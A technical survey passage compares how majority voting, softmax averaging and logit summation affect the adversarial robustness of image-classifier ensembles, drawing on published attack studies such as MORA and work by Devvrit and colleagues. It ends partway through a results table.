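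The formula is also symmetric around zero. A sub-model that the attacker has just fooled, with a margin of −0.1, has the same slope as one with a margin of 0.1, so the attack keeps pushing it for a while after its vote changes. Its slope falls to that of the sub-model with margin 1 only when its margin reaches −1. Yu and colleagues give each sub-model an extra weight in their attack. For two classes, this weight is the slope above times 2/M, but they set it to zero once the sub-model is wrong.

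No single value of τ suits every ensemble. A temperature of 0.1 is mild for networks with small logits but extreme for those with large logits. Even within one ensemble, a confident sub-model may need a high temperature to give a usable gradient, while a low temperature approximates the votes of less confident ones more closely. A tester who tries only one temperature may therefore conclude that the ensemble is robust when the surrogate is merely flat.

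### Softmax averaging can hide gradients too

Ordinary softmax averaging is the softened vote with τ = 1, so it has a milder form of the same weakness. It is differentiable everywhere, but the softmax is almost flat for a very confident sub-model, with a slope of about 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

A single network's gradient may be tiny, but its sign still gives the right direction until rounding errors swamp it. In an ensemble, the relative sizes of the sub-models' gradients matter even before then. Suppose three sub-models favor class A by margins of 10, 10 and 0.5. The third receives about 5,000 times as much weight as either of the others. The attack therefore starts by concentrating on a sub-model that can't change the result alone, since even if its probability for A fell to zero, the average would still be about 0.67 and A would win.

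Yu and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. When they averaged the probabilities of three sub-models in a Dverge ensemble, robust accuracy was 44.5% under PGD but 25.3% under their strongest attack. When they summed the logits instead, it was 38.0% under PGD and 36.8% under the strongest attack. PGD thus overestimated robust accuracy by about 19 points with softmax averaging and by about one point with logit summation.

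Saturation doesn't explain every such gap, though. For a GAL ensemble of eight sub-models, PGD overestimated robustness by 26 points under softmax averaging and by 23 under logit summation. GAL encourages the sub-models to have different gradients, which partly cancel when an attacker adds them, with or without a softmax.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) had tested for saturation four years earlier in *Strength in Numbers*. Their ensemble averaged the probabilities of four networks, trained adversarially as one large model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 52% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that computed gradients through the softmax. They worried that some of this accuracy might come from saturated softmax functions, so they also attacked the logits directly.

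In one of these, PGD lowered the average of the four networks' margins without using a softmax, and a confident network counted as much as a less confident one. The number of steps was doubled until accuracy stopped falling, at about 100 steps, where the ensemble's robust accuracy was 49.7%. Attacking a randomly chosen network at each step worked almost as well, but using only the largest of the four losses was much weaker. Limiting each network's loss also weakened the attack.

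They then removed the softmax from the ensemble itself and averaged the logits with the same weights, so that the attacker and the classifier used the same function. This version had a clean accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 87.6% with the softmax, and a robust accuracy of 48.7%. They concluded that if PGD was close to optimal against this version, the original ensemble's true robust accuracy was unlikely to be much below 48.7%.

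Applying the result from one ensemble to the other is an inference, because changing the combination rule changes the classifier. An image that fools the average of the logits may not fool the average of the probabilities, and vice versa. Still, the direct attack on the logits had lowered the original ensemble's accuracy by only two or three points, and part of that drop may have come from the extra steps. Yu and colleagues found a similarly small gap of about two points when they averaged the probabilities of three adversarially trained Dverge sub-models at ε = 0.03. Hidden gradients therefore seem to matter more for ensembles that rely on diversity training alone.

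When Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked each of the four networks separately, robust accuracy ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%, compared with 49.7% for the ensemble. One explanation they suggest but did not test is that each network is more confident on the images where it is robust, so its correct answers carry more weight in the average. If so, confidence would be useful evidence of correctness even under attack, at least among networks trained together against attacks on their average.

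### Softened votes in training

A majority vote can also come from a single network. In randomized smoothing, one network classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. Developers use this method to prove that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result. Training the network for this vote also requires gradients, here with respect to the network's weights.

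*MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020) points out that the expected share of votes over all possible noise is differentiable. If the image moves slightly, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it, and the fraction on A's side of the boundary changes smoothly. In practice, though, a computer estimates this share from a limited number of copies. Each copy contributes a 0 or a 1, so the estimate is still a vote count, which is flat between its jumps.

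Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by averaging the network's probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting its predicted classes. They ran PGD on this soft version, and the resulting adversarial examples also worked well against the hard vote. During training they used one to eight noisy copies per image. For testing they used up to 128, and more copies hardly strengthened the attack.

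They trained on the soft vote but computed their guarantees for the hard vote. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer under changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance rose to 58%, from 43% for the best earlier result. The soft vote was evidently close enough to the hard one to be worth training on. A surrogate is also less risky in training than in testing. If a poor one is used in training, the developer can see that the guarantees for the hard vote are weak, whereas a poor one used in an attack overstates the ensemble's robustness, and nobody has reason to doubt the score until a better attack appears.

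The order of averaging and taking the logarithm turned out to matter a great deal. Salman and colleagues average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm for the loss. An earlier attack, which its inventors found ineffective, computed a loss for each noisy copy and averaged the losses. The two-class formulas suggest why it failed. Averaging the losses weights each copy's margin by 1 − s, which is largest for copies that the network already gets wrong. Averaging the probabilities first weights each margin by s(1 − s). With one copy at a margin of 2 and another at −6, averaging the losses gives the copy at −6 about eight times as much weight as the other, although lowering its margin further can't change the vote. Averaging the probabilities first gives the copy at 2 about 40 times as much weight as the other. Averaging logarithms also amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the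 earlier attack in effect targeted a product rule that the classifier didn't use.

There is also a way to get a gradient from the hard votes themselves. Salman and colleagues use an identity called Stein's lemma, which gives the gradient of A's expected vote share at image x as

```
gradient = average over noise δ of [ (δ / σ²) × v(x + δ) ]
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and v is 1 if the network votes for A and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the noise patterns that led to a vote for A, so the result points towards images on which A gets more votes. The formula doesn't require differentiating the network, and it would apply equally to a vote among several sub-models.

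The estimate is right on average, but the attack was quite weak. Salman and colleagues suspect that the estimate varies too much from one sample of noise to the next, and a rough calculation from the formula supports this. If half the noisy copies vote for A, the true gradient has a length of at most about 0.4/σ. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the random error of an estimate from 128 copies typically has a length of about 3.5/σ, nearly nine times as much. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient would take almost 10,000 copies, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. The soft version gives a biased estimate when the number of copies is limited, yet it produced the strongest attacks Salman and colleagues found.

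MACER uses a softened vote without any attack. Zhai and colleagues train the network to increase the guaranteed distance, which grows with the winning class's lead over the runner-up. To make that distance differentiable, they replace each copy's vote with a softmax of its logits multiplied by a constant β, which equals 1/τ. Their loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on images that the classifier gets right but with too short a guaranteed distance. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, training took 39% less time than adversarial training and gave better results. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) bases its training method, AdvMacer, on the same softened estimate of the distance.

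## What must an attacker do to defeat each rule?

An attacker with a usable gradient still has to choose which sub-models to push and how far. To beat a majority vote of three, the attacker must make two sub-models misclassify the input, though each can do so by a tiny margin. Under logit summation, the summed margin must fall below zero, and a single sub-model can supply the whole drop. Under softmax averaging, one sub-model can supply only part of the drop, because its contribution to the summed probability gap never falls below −1.

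A small cost model shows how much this matters. Three sub-models choose between A, the correct class, and B. The attacker spends effort on each sub-model separately, and effort on one doesn't affect the others. Sub-model i starts with a positive margin m_i, which falls by r_i for each unit of effort. Reaching a tie then costs

```
majority vote:    the two smallest values of m_i / r_i, added together
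logit summation:  (m_1 + m_2 + m_3) / (the largest r_i)
```

and the slightest further effort makes B win. Softmax averaging has no formula this short. A sub-model with margin m contributes tanh(m/2) to the summed gap, and the attacker needs the cheapest set of efforts that brings the three contributions to a total of zero.

Take margins of 2, 2 and 6, each of which falls by one unit per unit of effort.

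- The vote costs 4. The attacker turns the two less confident sub-models and ignores the other.
- Softmax averaging costs about 6.2. The confident sub-model contributes 0.995, and moderate effort hardly changes that, so the attacker leaves it alone. The other two must together contribute −0.995, which takes a margin of about −1.09 on each.
- Logit summation costs 10, however the attacker divides the effort.

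Now let the margins be 2, 2 and 1, and let the third fall by five units per unit of effort.

- Logit summation costs only 1. The third margin drops from 1 to −4 and cancels the other two.
- The vote costs 2.2, of which 0.2 turns the third sub-model and 2 turns one of the others.
- Softmax averaging costs about 2.5. The third sub-model can contribute no less than −1, while the other two start at 0.76 each, so the attacker also has to weaken one of them. The cheapest attack spends 0.78 on the third, whose margin ends at −2.9, and 1.73 on another, whose margin ends at 0.27. Only one of the three sub-models is then wrong.

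Logit summation can be the hardest rule to defeat or the easiest, depending on how fast each sub-model's margin falls under attack. If all margins fall equally fast, it never takes less effort to defeat than the vote, because the attacker has to cancel all three margins, not just the two smallest. But the attacker can also put all the effort into the sub-model that moves most easily, until it outweighs the others. Suppose the margins are 2, 2 and 1, and one unit of effort lowers either of the first two by 1. If the third margin falls twice as fast, both rules take 2.5 units to defeat. If it falls faster than that, logit summation is easier to defeat than the vote.

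A margin may fall quickly only because the sub-model's logits are large. Dividing the third sub-model's logits by five changes its margin from 1 to 0.2 and its rate from 5 to 1. An attacker still needs 2.2 units of effort to defeat the vote, but now needs 4.2 instead of 1 to defeat logit summation. A developer could therefore make logit summation harder to beat, in this model, without making any sub-model more robust.

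### Effort on one sub-model usually moves the others

The model assumes that an attacker can change one sub-model's output without changing the others'. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) tested something close to this with four classifiers and 25 images of one class. For each image and each of the 15 possible groups of classifiers, the researchers looked for a small change to the image that fooled every classifier in the group and no others. Two attack methods each succeeded in every case.

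Selective attacks are therefore possible, but the sizes of the changes they required did not add up across classifiers as they do in the model. On average, fooling more classifiers took smaller changes. This is probably because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one classifier to another, so fooling some classifiers while keeping others correct requires a larger change. Someone attacking an ensemble has no reason to keep any classifier correct.

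At the opposite extreme, one unit of effort could lower all three margins at once, each at its own rate. The table gives the effort required under both assumptions.

| Margins | Fall per unit of effort | Effort carries over? | Majority vote | Softmax averaging | Logit summation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 4 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | Fully | 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 5 | No | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
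| 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 5 | Fully | 2 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

With margins of 2, 2 and 6, carry-over makes every rule easier to defeat and narrows the differences between them. When the third sub-model is easily moved, carry-over hardly helps the attacker against majority voting, because turning a second sub-model still takes two units of effort. But it makes softmax averaging easier to defeat than voting. The ranking of the rules therefore depends on the margins, how fast they fall and how much the sub-models share weaknesses, which diversity training tries to change.

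The model also assumes that effort spent on fooling one sub-model is unavailable for fooling the others. Under the usual limit, though, an attacker can change every pixel by the full ε, so if two sub-models respond to different pixels, attacking one doesn't limit the attack on the other. The attacker faces a trade-off only where fooling one sub-model requires making a pixel brighter and fooling the other requires making it darker.

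### Attacking a vote one sub-model at a time

Because adding the logits can waste the permitted change on one sub-model, Devvrit and colleagues designed three other attacks on majority votes in 2020. The most successful goes after the weakest sub-model first:

1. Run every sub-model on the current image, and stop if the vote is already wrong.
2. Among the sub-models that are still right, pick the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability.
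3. Take one small attack step against that sub-model alone.
4. Bring the image back within the limit ε and start again.

Step 3 can use any iterative white-box attack. The targeted sub-model may change between iterations, because an update against one may leave another as the least confident. In the cost model with margins of 2, 2 and 6, this procedure finds the minimum-cost attack.

Attacking the least confident sub-model first doesn't always work, because low confidence is only a rough guide to how easily an attacker can change a sub-model's prediction. A sub-model with a margin of 1 that falls by 0.1 per unit of effort takes 10 units to change, while one with a margin of 3 that falls by 1 takes only 3, yet the procedure starts with the sub-model whose margin is 1. With more than two classes, the procedure may also push two sub-models to different wrong classes. The vote is then a three-way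 tie, which the correct class may still win.

Another of their attacks adds up a separate loss for each sub-model. They used the C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which in its usual form is the margin with a lower limit. They set the limit at zero, so a sub-model stops contributing to the total loss once it is wrong. Each sub-model's margin is measured against its own strongest wrong class, whereas a sum of logits has a single strongest wrong class for the whole ensemble.

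The remaining attack applies the same loss to a bare majority of the sub-models, and tries every possible selection. An ensemble of three sub-models has three possible pairs, one of nine has 126 groups of five, and one of 21 has 352,716 groups of eleven, so the method only suits small ensembles.

The comparison of the attacks used a vote of three CIFAR-10 models, each adversarially trained in a different way. One trained on plain PGD examples, and the other two used TRADES and MART, whose losses combine accuracy on clean images with robustness. The perturbation limit ε was about 0.03.

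| Attack method | Target of each step | Robust accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | Summed logits | 77.05% |
| AutoAttack, shortened | Summed logits | 65.22% |
| PGD | Weakest sub-model | 63.29% |
| PGD | Summed logits | 63.18% |
| PGD | C&W losses of all three | 61.26% |
| PGD | C&W losses of a pair | 60.59% |
| FAB | Weakest sub-model | 59.63% |
| AutoAttack, shortened | Weakest sub-model | 57.32% |

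The shortened AutoAttack contained only two of the suite's four attacks, both versions of PGD. On a sample of 1,000 images, the two omitted attacks had found one more adversarial example.

Attacking the weakest sub-model instead of the summed logits lowered robust accuracy by about 8 points under AutoAttack and by 17 under FAB, but not at all under plain PGD. On a vote of three MART models, it made PGD weaker, leaving 60.93% robust accuracy instead of 57.40%. Targeting the weakest sub-model is therefore not inherently more effective. It's also odd that AutoAttack, normally the stronger method, did worse than PGD when both used the summed logits.

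The likely explanation is that AutoAttack and FAB don't push an image further once the surrogate, the summed logits, misclassifies it. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so its result lies just past the surrogate's decision boundary. AutoAttack runs its later attacks only on images for which the earlier ones failed, so an image that the surrogate misclassifies gets no further attempts, even if the majority vote is still correct. PGD keeps raising the loss for all its steps and may cause a second sub-model to misclassify the image in the process.

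Devvrit and colleagues also tested the three models individually on adversarial examples made for their summed logits. The TRADES model classified 65.5% of the images correctly and the MART model 66.8%, but the PGD-trained model, the least robust of the three, classified only 48.8% correctly. With three TRADES models, none of which is that much weaker than the others, accuracy under the two versions of AutoAttack differed by only about 4 points (58.85% and 54.90%).

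### Weighting the sub-models

The attack by Yu and colleagues, called MORA for "model-reweighing attack", does not choose one sub-model at a time. At every step it gives each sub-model a weight. The weight depends on how fast the ensemble's lead for the correct class would change if that sub-model's margin changed. Let k_m be the margin of sub-model m, and M the number of sub-models. Let s be the softmax of the sub-model's logits divided by a temperature τ, with s_y for the correct class and s_w for its strongest rival. The weights are

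```
if k_m > 0:
  logit summation:    λ_m = 1
  softmax averaging:  λ_m = (1/M) × s_w × (1 + s_y − s_w),   with τ = 1
  majority vote:      λ_m = (1/(τ×M)) × s_w × (1 + s_y − s_w)
if k_m ≤ 0:
  every rule:         λ_m = 0
```

For softmax averaging and votes, a sub-model's weight is the rate at which s_y − s_w shrinks as its logit for the rival class rises and its other logits stay the same. Under softmax averaging, a sub-model that assigns probability 0.6 to the correct class and 0.3 to the rival has a weight of 0.39/M. One that assigns them 0.98 and 0.01 has a weight of about 0.02/M, a twentieth as much.

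The attack treats the weights as constants while it computes the gradient, and it applies them to the raw logits:

```
loss = cross-entropy of [ β × norm(λ_1×z_1 + ... + λ_M×z_M) + (1 − β) × norm(z_E) ]
```

Here z_m is the list of logits from sub-model m, and z_E is the list of the ensemble's scores under its combination rule. While the correct class is ahead, norm divides a list by the correct class's lead, so that the loss doesn't flatten when the lead is very large. The constant β sets the balance between the weighted logits and the ensemble's scores in the attack. The standard version spends 100 steps on each of five values of β, from 0 to 1. A longer version adds 100 steps targeting each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 1,400 steps.

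Setting the weight to zero once a sub-model is wrong makes sense against a vote, where lowering its margin further gains nothing. Under logit summation, lowering it further can still help the attack. In the example with margins of 2, 2 and 1, the easiest attack lowers the third sub-model's margin from 1 to −4, but the weighted part of MORA's loss would stop lowering it at zero. The part that uses z_E can lower it further because it still includes every sub-model. In the experiments, weighting made almost no difference under logit summation. For example, the robust accuracy of a GAL ensemble of eight sub-models was 31.28% without the weights and 31.57% with them.

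The temperature in the weights also does not have to be low enough to imitate a vote closely. The paper's main text gives τ = 0.1 for votes, but an appendix reports using fixed values of 10 for votes and 5 for softmax averaging, because a higher temperature can speed up the attack. At τ = 10, the weights are nearly equal unless the logits are very large, so the attack differs from one on a plain sum of logits mainly because it drops the sub-models that are already wrong.

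For a majority vote of three ADP sub-models at ε = 0.01, the older baseline evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 41.62%. PGD with momentum, which blends each step with the previous ones, lowered it to 9.32%. AutoAttack lowered it to 6.13% and the longer version of MORA to 0.29%, so almost all the apparent robustness was due to weak attacks.

The weights account for little of this. Yu and colleagues started from plain PGD and added MORA's components one by one. The table shows the robust accuracy of three voting ensembles after each addition.

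| Component added | ADP, 3 sub-models | Dverge, 3 sub-models | GAL, 8 sub-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PGD) | 13.31% | 36.06% | 51.37% |
| Momentum | 9.32% | 31.48% | 49.56% |
| Stopping at the first success | 5.04% | 28.45% | 44.92% |
| Large steps that shrink over time | 4.54% | 28.14% | 29.36% |
| Sub-models' own logits in the loss | 0.56% | 27.98% | 27.90% |
| Normalised logits | 0.73% | 29.79% | 29.27% |
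| Weights | 0.59% | 23.47% | 21.62% |
| Runs towards each wrong class | 0.29% | 22.91% | 20.16% |

Against ADP, robust accuracy had already fallen to 0.56% once the loss included the sub-models' own logits. The weights helped the attack much more against Dverge and GAL, where they lowered robust accuracy by 6 and 8 points. For GAL, the largest drop came from changing the step size, which has nothing to do with ensembles. The components might have different effects if added in a different order, but the table shows that the large gap between PGD and MORA has several causes.

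MORA also tends to succeed quickly. Against Dverge ensembles, it outperformed 500 steps of several standard attacks after only 7 to 10 steps under softmax averaging, 20 to 23 under logit summation and 26 to 82 under majority voting. The speed-up was smaller for GAL ensembles of three sub-models, where MORA needed 213 steps under softmax averaging and 412 under logit summation.

These attack comparisons date from 2020 and 2022, and a brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no repetition of either. Attack results can also make an ensemble look less robust than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) traces one near-zero robust accuracy to an attack that changed the inputs by up to 20 times the stated limit.

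### How many sub-models have to fail?

Yu and colleagues counted how many of eight sub-models were wrong when the ensemble failed. Under majority voting, at least four had to be wrong, because a tie counted as a success for the attacker. Three were often enough under softmax averaging, and two under logit summation.

Under softmax averaging, three wrong sub-models can reduce the summed probability gap between the correct class and the winning wrong class by at most 3. For the attack to succeed, the other five must therefore contribute no more than 3 in total, or 0.6 each on average. With two classes, that means they give the correct class an average probability of at most 80%. The attack must either lower the confidence of the sub-models it doesn't fool or find images on which their confidence was already low enough.

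Fooling one sub-model can take more effort than fooling two. For example, three sub-models might favor the correct class by logit margins of 2, 2 and 6, with an attack on one having no effect on the others. Defeating logit summation through a single sub-model then requires lowering its margin by more than 10, while defeating majority voting by flipping the two weaker sub-models requires a total reduction of just over 4.

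*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) warns that an attack on the averaged output of two networks may succeed by fooling only one of them by a large margin. Its attacks therefore combine both networks' losses in a function designed to favour images on which both fail. Fooling one network by a large margin can be enough to defeat averaging, but it may win over too few sub-models to defeat a majority vote.

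*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) sets a stricter goal: to lower the accuracy of whichever classifier stays most accurate under attack. The experiment used five ImageNet networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly, with averaged logits as a baseline. Reweighting the networks over several rounds improved the attack considerably. The best network's accuracy was far above the average, so lowering the average is a different task from making every network fail. Defeating a majority vote falls between the two, because the attacker must fool more than half the sub-models but can ignore those that are hardest to fool.

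### Making examples that transfer

All these attacks need the sub-models' weights. An attacker who lacks them can attack stand-in models and rely on transfer. An attacker who uses several stand-ins must also decide how to merge their outputs.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared merging the stand-ins' logits, probabilities or losses. They used four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks and 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly. Each time, they attacked three networks together, changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and tested the altered images on the fourth. The table shows how often the fourth network misclassified them under the strongest attack, which adds momentum to repeated gradient steps.

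| Held-out network | Merged logits | Merged probabilities | Merged losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Merging logits transferred best in all twelve comparisons, including those with two weaker attacks, by between 1 and 9 points. The researchers attribute this to logits keeping fine detail about how the probabilities relate to one another.

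The gradients may also help explain this. Suppose there are two classes and three stand-ins have margins of 4, 0 and −4. Merging the logits gives each stand-in a third of the total weight in the gradient. Merging the probabilities gives 88% to the one with a margin of 0 and about 6% to each of the others. Merging the losses gives 65% to the one with a margin of −4, which is already wrong, and only about 1% to the one with a margin of 4. An attacker who doesn't know the target would presumably want a change that moves every stand-in, since that is more likely to exploit a weakness the target shares. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

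The attacker doesn't have to merge models the same way the defender does, and may not even know the defender's combination rule. But the rule still affects whether the resulting images fool the ensemble. If a transferred image fools each of three sub-models independently, and always with the same wrong class, then by Condorcet's theorem voting helps against attacks that usually fail on a single sub-model and hurts against those that usually succeed. For example, an attack that fools each sub-model 88% of the time would beat the vote about 96% of the time.

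Dong and colleagues found much lower success rates against targets with adversarial training. They held out one of three such networks at a time and attacked six other models together, and the held-out network failed on 23% to 40% of the images. It had been trained with adversarial examples from several other models, a strong defence on ImageNet in 2017. Later defences did better. *RobustBlack* (2024) added a robust model to the attacker's stand-ins, because robust models' gradients resemble one another more than those of ordinary models. This raised the success rate by up to 6.42 percentage points, but the best result against the strongest defence was only 12.5%.

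Access to the actual sub-models matters far more than the merging method. *What's in the box?!* (2021) studied a developer who trains a set of deliberately different models and ships one at random in each copy of a product. Someone who buys several copies can attack their models together. With 20 PGD steps at ε = 0.031, an attacker with all the models reduced the accuracy of each to nearly zero, while an attacker with fewer did less damage.

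Attackers have since refined how they choose and weight stand-ins. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes methods such as AdaEA and SMER. AdaEA adjusts the stand-ins' weights and reduces conflicts between their gradients, while SMER attacks the stand-ins one at a time and learns their weights by trial and error. In the paper's tests, attacks with several stand-ins consistently did best against convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, but were less consistent against transformers.

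Merging logits is still common. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) selects surrogate models from a large pool to reduce computation, and merges their logits because this is simple and effective. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the logits of two networks, weighting them equally.

Recent work on other kinds of data has attacked ensembles but has not compared combination rules. *NatGVD* (2025) attacks systems that look for security flaws in program code. A majority vote of three such systems gave some protection, but it also flagged many harmless programs, perhaps too many for practical use. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests software that detects network intrusions. The attack success rate was 0.56 against ordinary models, 0.25 against adversarially trained ones and 0.03 against an adversarially trained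 ensemble. The drop from 0.25 to 0.03 suggests that combining models helped.

### When the attacker sees only the winning label

A black-box attacker can also query the target directly. If the system returns probabilities or summed logits, the attacker can try a small change and see whether it reduced the correct class's lead, even if that class still wins. If the system returns only the winning class, most small changes leave the reply unchanged. With ten classes, each such reply carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and much less when the attacker can predict it.

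A published vote count is somewhere between the two. With three sub-models, the attacker sees the count go from 3–0 to 2–1 when the first sub-model changes its vote, which shows progress before the ensemble's answer changes. But the attacker can't tell from the count how close the next sub-model is to changing its vote.

*Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) recommends a vote of three intrusion detectors partly for this reason. It argues that voting obstructs black-box attacks that estimate gradients, such as NES (natural evolution strategies). NES adds random noise to many copies of an input, sends them to the model, and averages the noise patterns, weighted by the scores the model returns. When every copy gets the same label, the scores don't distinguish the patterns, so the estimate contains no useful direction. In its experiments, the attack success rate against the vote was close to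 0% for nine types of malicious traffic.

The study also argues that an attacker has to defeat all the detectors, but under a majority rule two of the three would be enough. Obstructing NES is a black-box form of gradient masking, and NES works again near a decision boundary. If 1% of the noisy copies change the label, 100 queries yield about one informative reply, so the attack needs many queries but is still possible.

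Label-only attacks such as RayS avoid the flat regions by measuring the distance to the point where the label changes. If the label changes only once along a line, ten queries can locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length, because each query halves the remaining interval. The attacker then tries slightly different directions and keeps those in which the label changes sooner.

In 2020, Devvrit and colleagues tested three voting ensembles with RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels. With three TRADES models, robust accuracy was 62.6% under RayS and 54.9% under AutoAttack aimed at the weakest sub-model. Replacing one of the three with a PGD-trained model gave 61.6% and 56.0%. For an ensemble of PGD, TRADES and MART models, the gap between the two attacks was about 5 points. Each RayS figure has a sampling error of roughly one point, so the differences among the three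 ensembles under RayS mean little. Having only labels weakened the attack by 5 to 8 points in these tests.

A system can average probabilities or add logits and still reveal only the winning class. An attacker who relies on NES would then get replies that rarely change with small changes to the input, just as with a vote. The rule does affect the decision boundary that a label-only attacker explores. With two classes and an odd number of sub-models, nearly every point on a vote's boundary lies on the boundary of exactly one sub-model, while the others are evenly split. The attacker can find out there how to change that sub-model's prediction but learns nothing about the others. On the boundary of a softmax average or a logit sum, the direction that lowers the ensemble's score depends on all the sub-models.

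## Which rule held up best when the same sub-models were attacked?

A fair comparison of the rules uses the same sub-model weights for each rule and attacks each version with a method suited to it. Two studies of image classifiers did this and reached opposite conclusions. In 2020, Devvrit and colleagues found that majority voting could withstand attacks much better than logit summation. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found that logit summation was the most robust of the three rules and majority voting was usually the least robust.

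### Adversarially trained models, 2020

Devvrit and colleagues combined three CIFAR-10 models at a time, each adversarially trained separately, and set ε to about 0.03. They attacked logit summation with AutoAttack. They tried several attacks on majority voting, the strongest of which was AutoAttack aimed at the weakest sub-model. They didn't test softmax averaging.

| Sub-models | Best sub-model alone | Logit summation | Majority vote |
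|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES models | 54.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| Three MART models | 54.9% | 55.7% | 57.0% (weaker attacks only) |
| One PGD-trained, one TRADES, one MART | 54.9% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Best trio from five similarly robust defences | 54.9% | 57.9% | 59.2% |

With three TRADES models that differed only in their random starting weights, logit summation was 1.5 points ahead of majority voting. This lead is uncertain because majority voting was tested against a shortened AutoAttack with extra restarts, and the paper doesn't give the settings for the attack on the summed logits.

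Majority voting seems to hold up best for three MART models, but it was tested only against attacks weaker than AutoAttack. With TRADES models, majority voting kept 57.1% accuracy under those attacks and 54.9% under AutoAttack. A similar drop would put the MART vote at about 54.8%, slightly below logit summation.

The study is known for its result on the mixed trio. Majority voting gave 57.3% robust accuracy, while logit summation gave 51.9%, less than the TRADES or MART model alone. The PGD-trained model was the weakest of the three, with 46.9% under direct attack. The attack on the summed logits reduced its accuracy almost as much, to 48.8%, while the other two models scored 11 to 12 points higher than under direct attack. Fooling the PGD-trained model was evidently enough to make the summed prediction wrong in most cases.

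The vote benefited from including the same weak model. Replacing one of three TRADES models with the PGD-trained one raised the vote's robust accuracy from 54.9% to 56.0%, and replacing another with a MART model raised it to 57.3%. To see how different the models were, Devvrit and colleagues attacked them separately and compared the directions of the resulting changes to the image. The cosine of the angle between these changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.49 for two TRADES models but only 0.20 for a TRADES model and a PGD-trained one. A change that fools the PGD-trained model therefore does little to fool a TRADES model, and under a vote the attacker still has to fool a second model.

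Even three PGD-trained models differed considerably, with a cosine of 0.24. Their majority vote was 54.2% accurate under the weaker attacks, 5 points more than one PGD-trained model alone, whereas voting gained about 3 points for TRADES. Among all 35 possible trios from seven defences, the most robust reached 59.8% by voting. That trio included the PGD-trained model, the weakest of the seven, and TRADES-AWP, the trio's strongest member, which reached 57.6% alone.

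### Diversity-trained models, 2022

Yu and colleagues compared all three rules on ensembles of three, five and eight small networks with the same architecture. The networks were trained for diversity with one of four methods, mostly without adversarial training. The table shows the ensembles' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 under the longer version of MORA.

| Training | Sub-models | Softmax averaging | Majority vote | Logit summation |
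|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| ADP | 5 | 0.67% | 0.62% | 0.89% |
| ADP | 8 | 1.32% | 1.65% | 1.93% |
| Dverge | 3 | 25.26% | 22.91% | 36.84% |
| Dverge | 5 | 39.50% | 34.46% | 49.59% |
| Dverge | 8 | 55.57% | 46.10% | 60.49% |
| GAL | 3 | 0.51% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| GAL | 5 | 16.05% | 12.25% | 19.40% |
| GAL | 8 | 27.44% | 20.16% | 30.66% |
| TRS | 3 | 7.60% | 5.44% | 12.07% |
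| TRS | 5 | 12.47% | 8.38% | 15.82% |
| TRS | 8 | 15.64% | 10.69% | 18.17% |

Logit summation was the most robust rule in ten of the twelve ensembles, and majority voting was the least robust in nine. With five Dverge sub-models, logit summation beat softmax averaging by 10 points and voting by 15. Voting beat softmax averaging with eight ADP sub-models, and logit summation came last with three ADP or three GAL sub-models, so the paper's description of voting as the least robust option for every defence is slightly too strong.

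Those two exceptions for logit summation are weak evidence about the rules, because the attack defeated the ensemble under all three, leaving less than 1% of images correctly classified. On a test set of 10,000 images, the difference between 0.34% and 0.21% is 13 images.

Majority voting may do slightly worse here because the study counts ties as successes for the attacker, whereas Devvrit and colleagues broke them at random. But voting trailed by 15 points for Dverge, and ties can't easily explain that whole gap, because five sub-models can tie for first place only if they vote for at least three different classes, as in a 2–2–1 split.

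All four training methods had published results for softmax averaging. *Supplementary Material for Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) confirms this for ADP, on which the two studies disagree, by giving its formula as an average of the sub-models' probabilities. ADP also uses this average during training, because its loss includes a term for how spread out the averaged probabilities are. Even so, with five or eight sub-models, ADP did no better under softmax averaging than under logit summation.

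A developer can change the combination rule without retraining. For the five Dverge sub-models, switching from the published rule to logit summation raised measured robust accuracy from 39.5% to 49.6%, while clean accuracy went from 92.4% to 92.3%.

Yu and colleagues also tested Dverge ensembles that had gone through adversarial training, this time at ε = 0.03.

| Sub-models | Softmax averaging | Majority vote | Logit summation |
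|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.65% | 38.24% | 42.63% |
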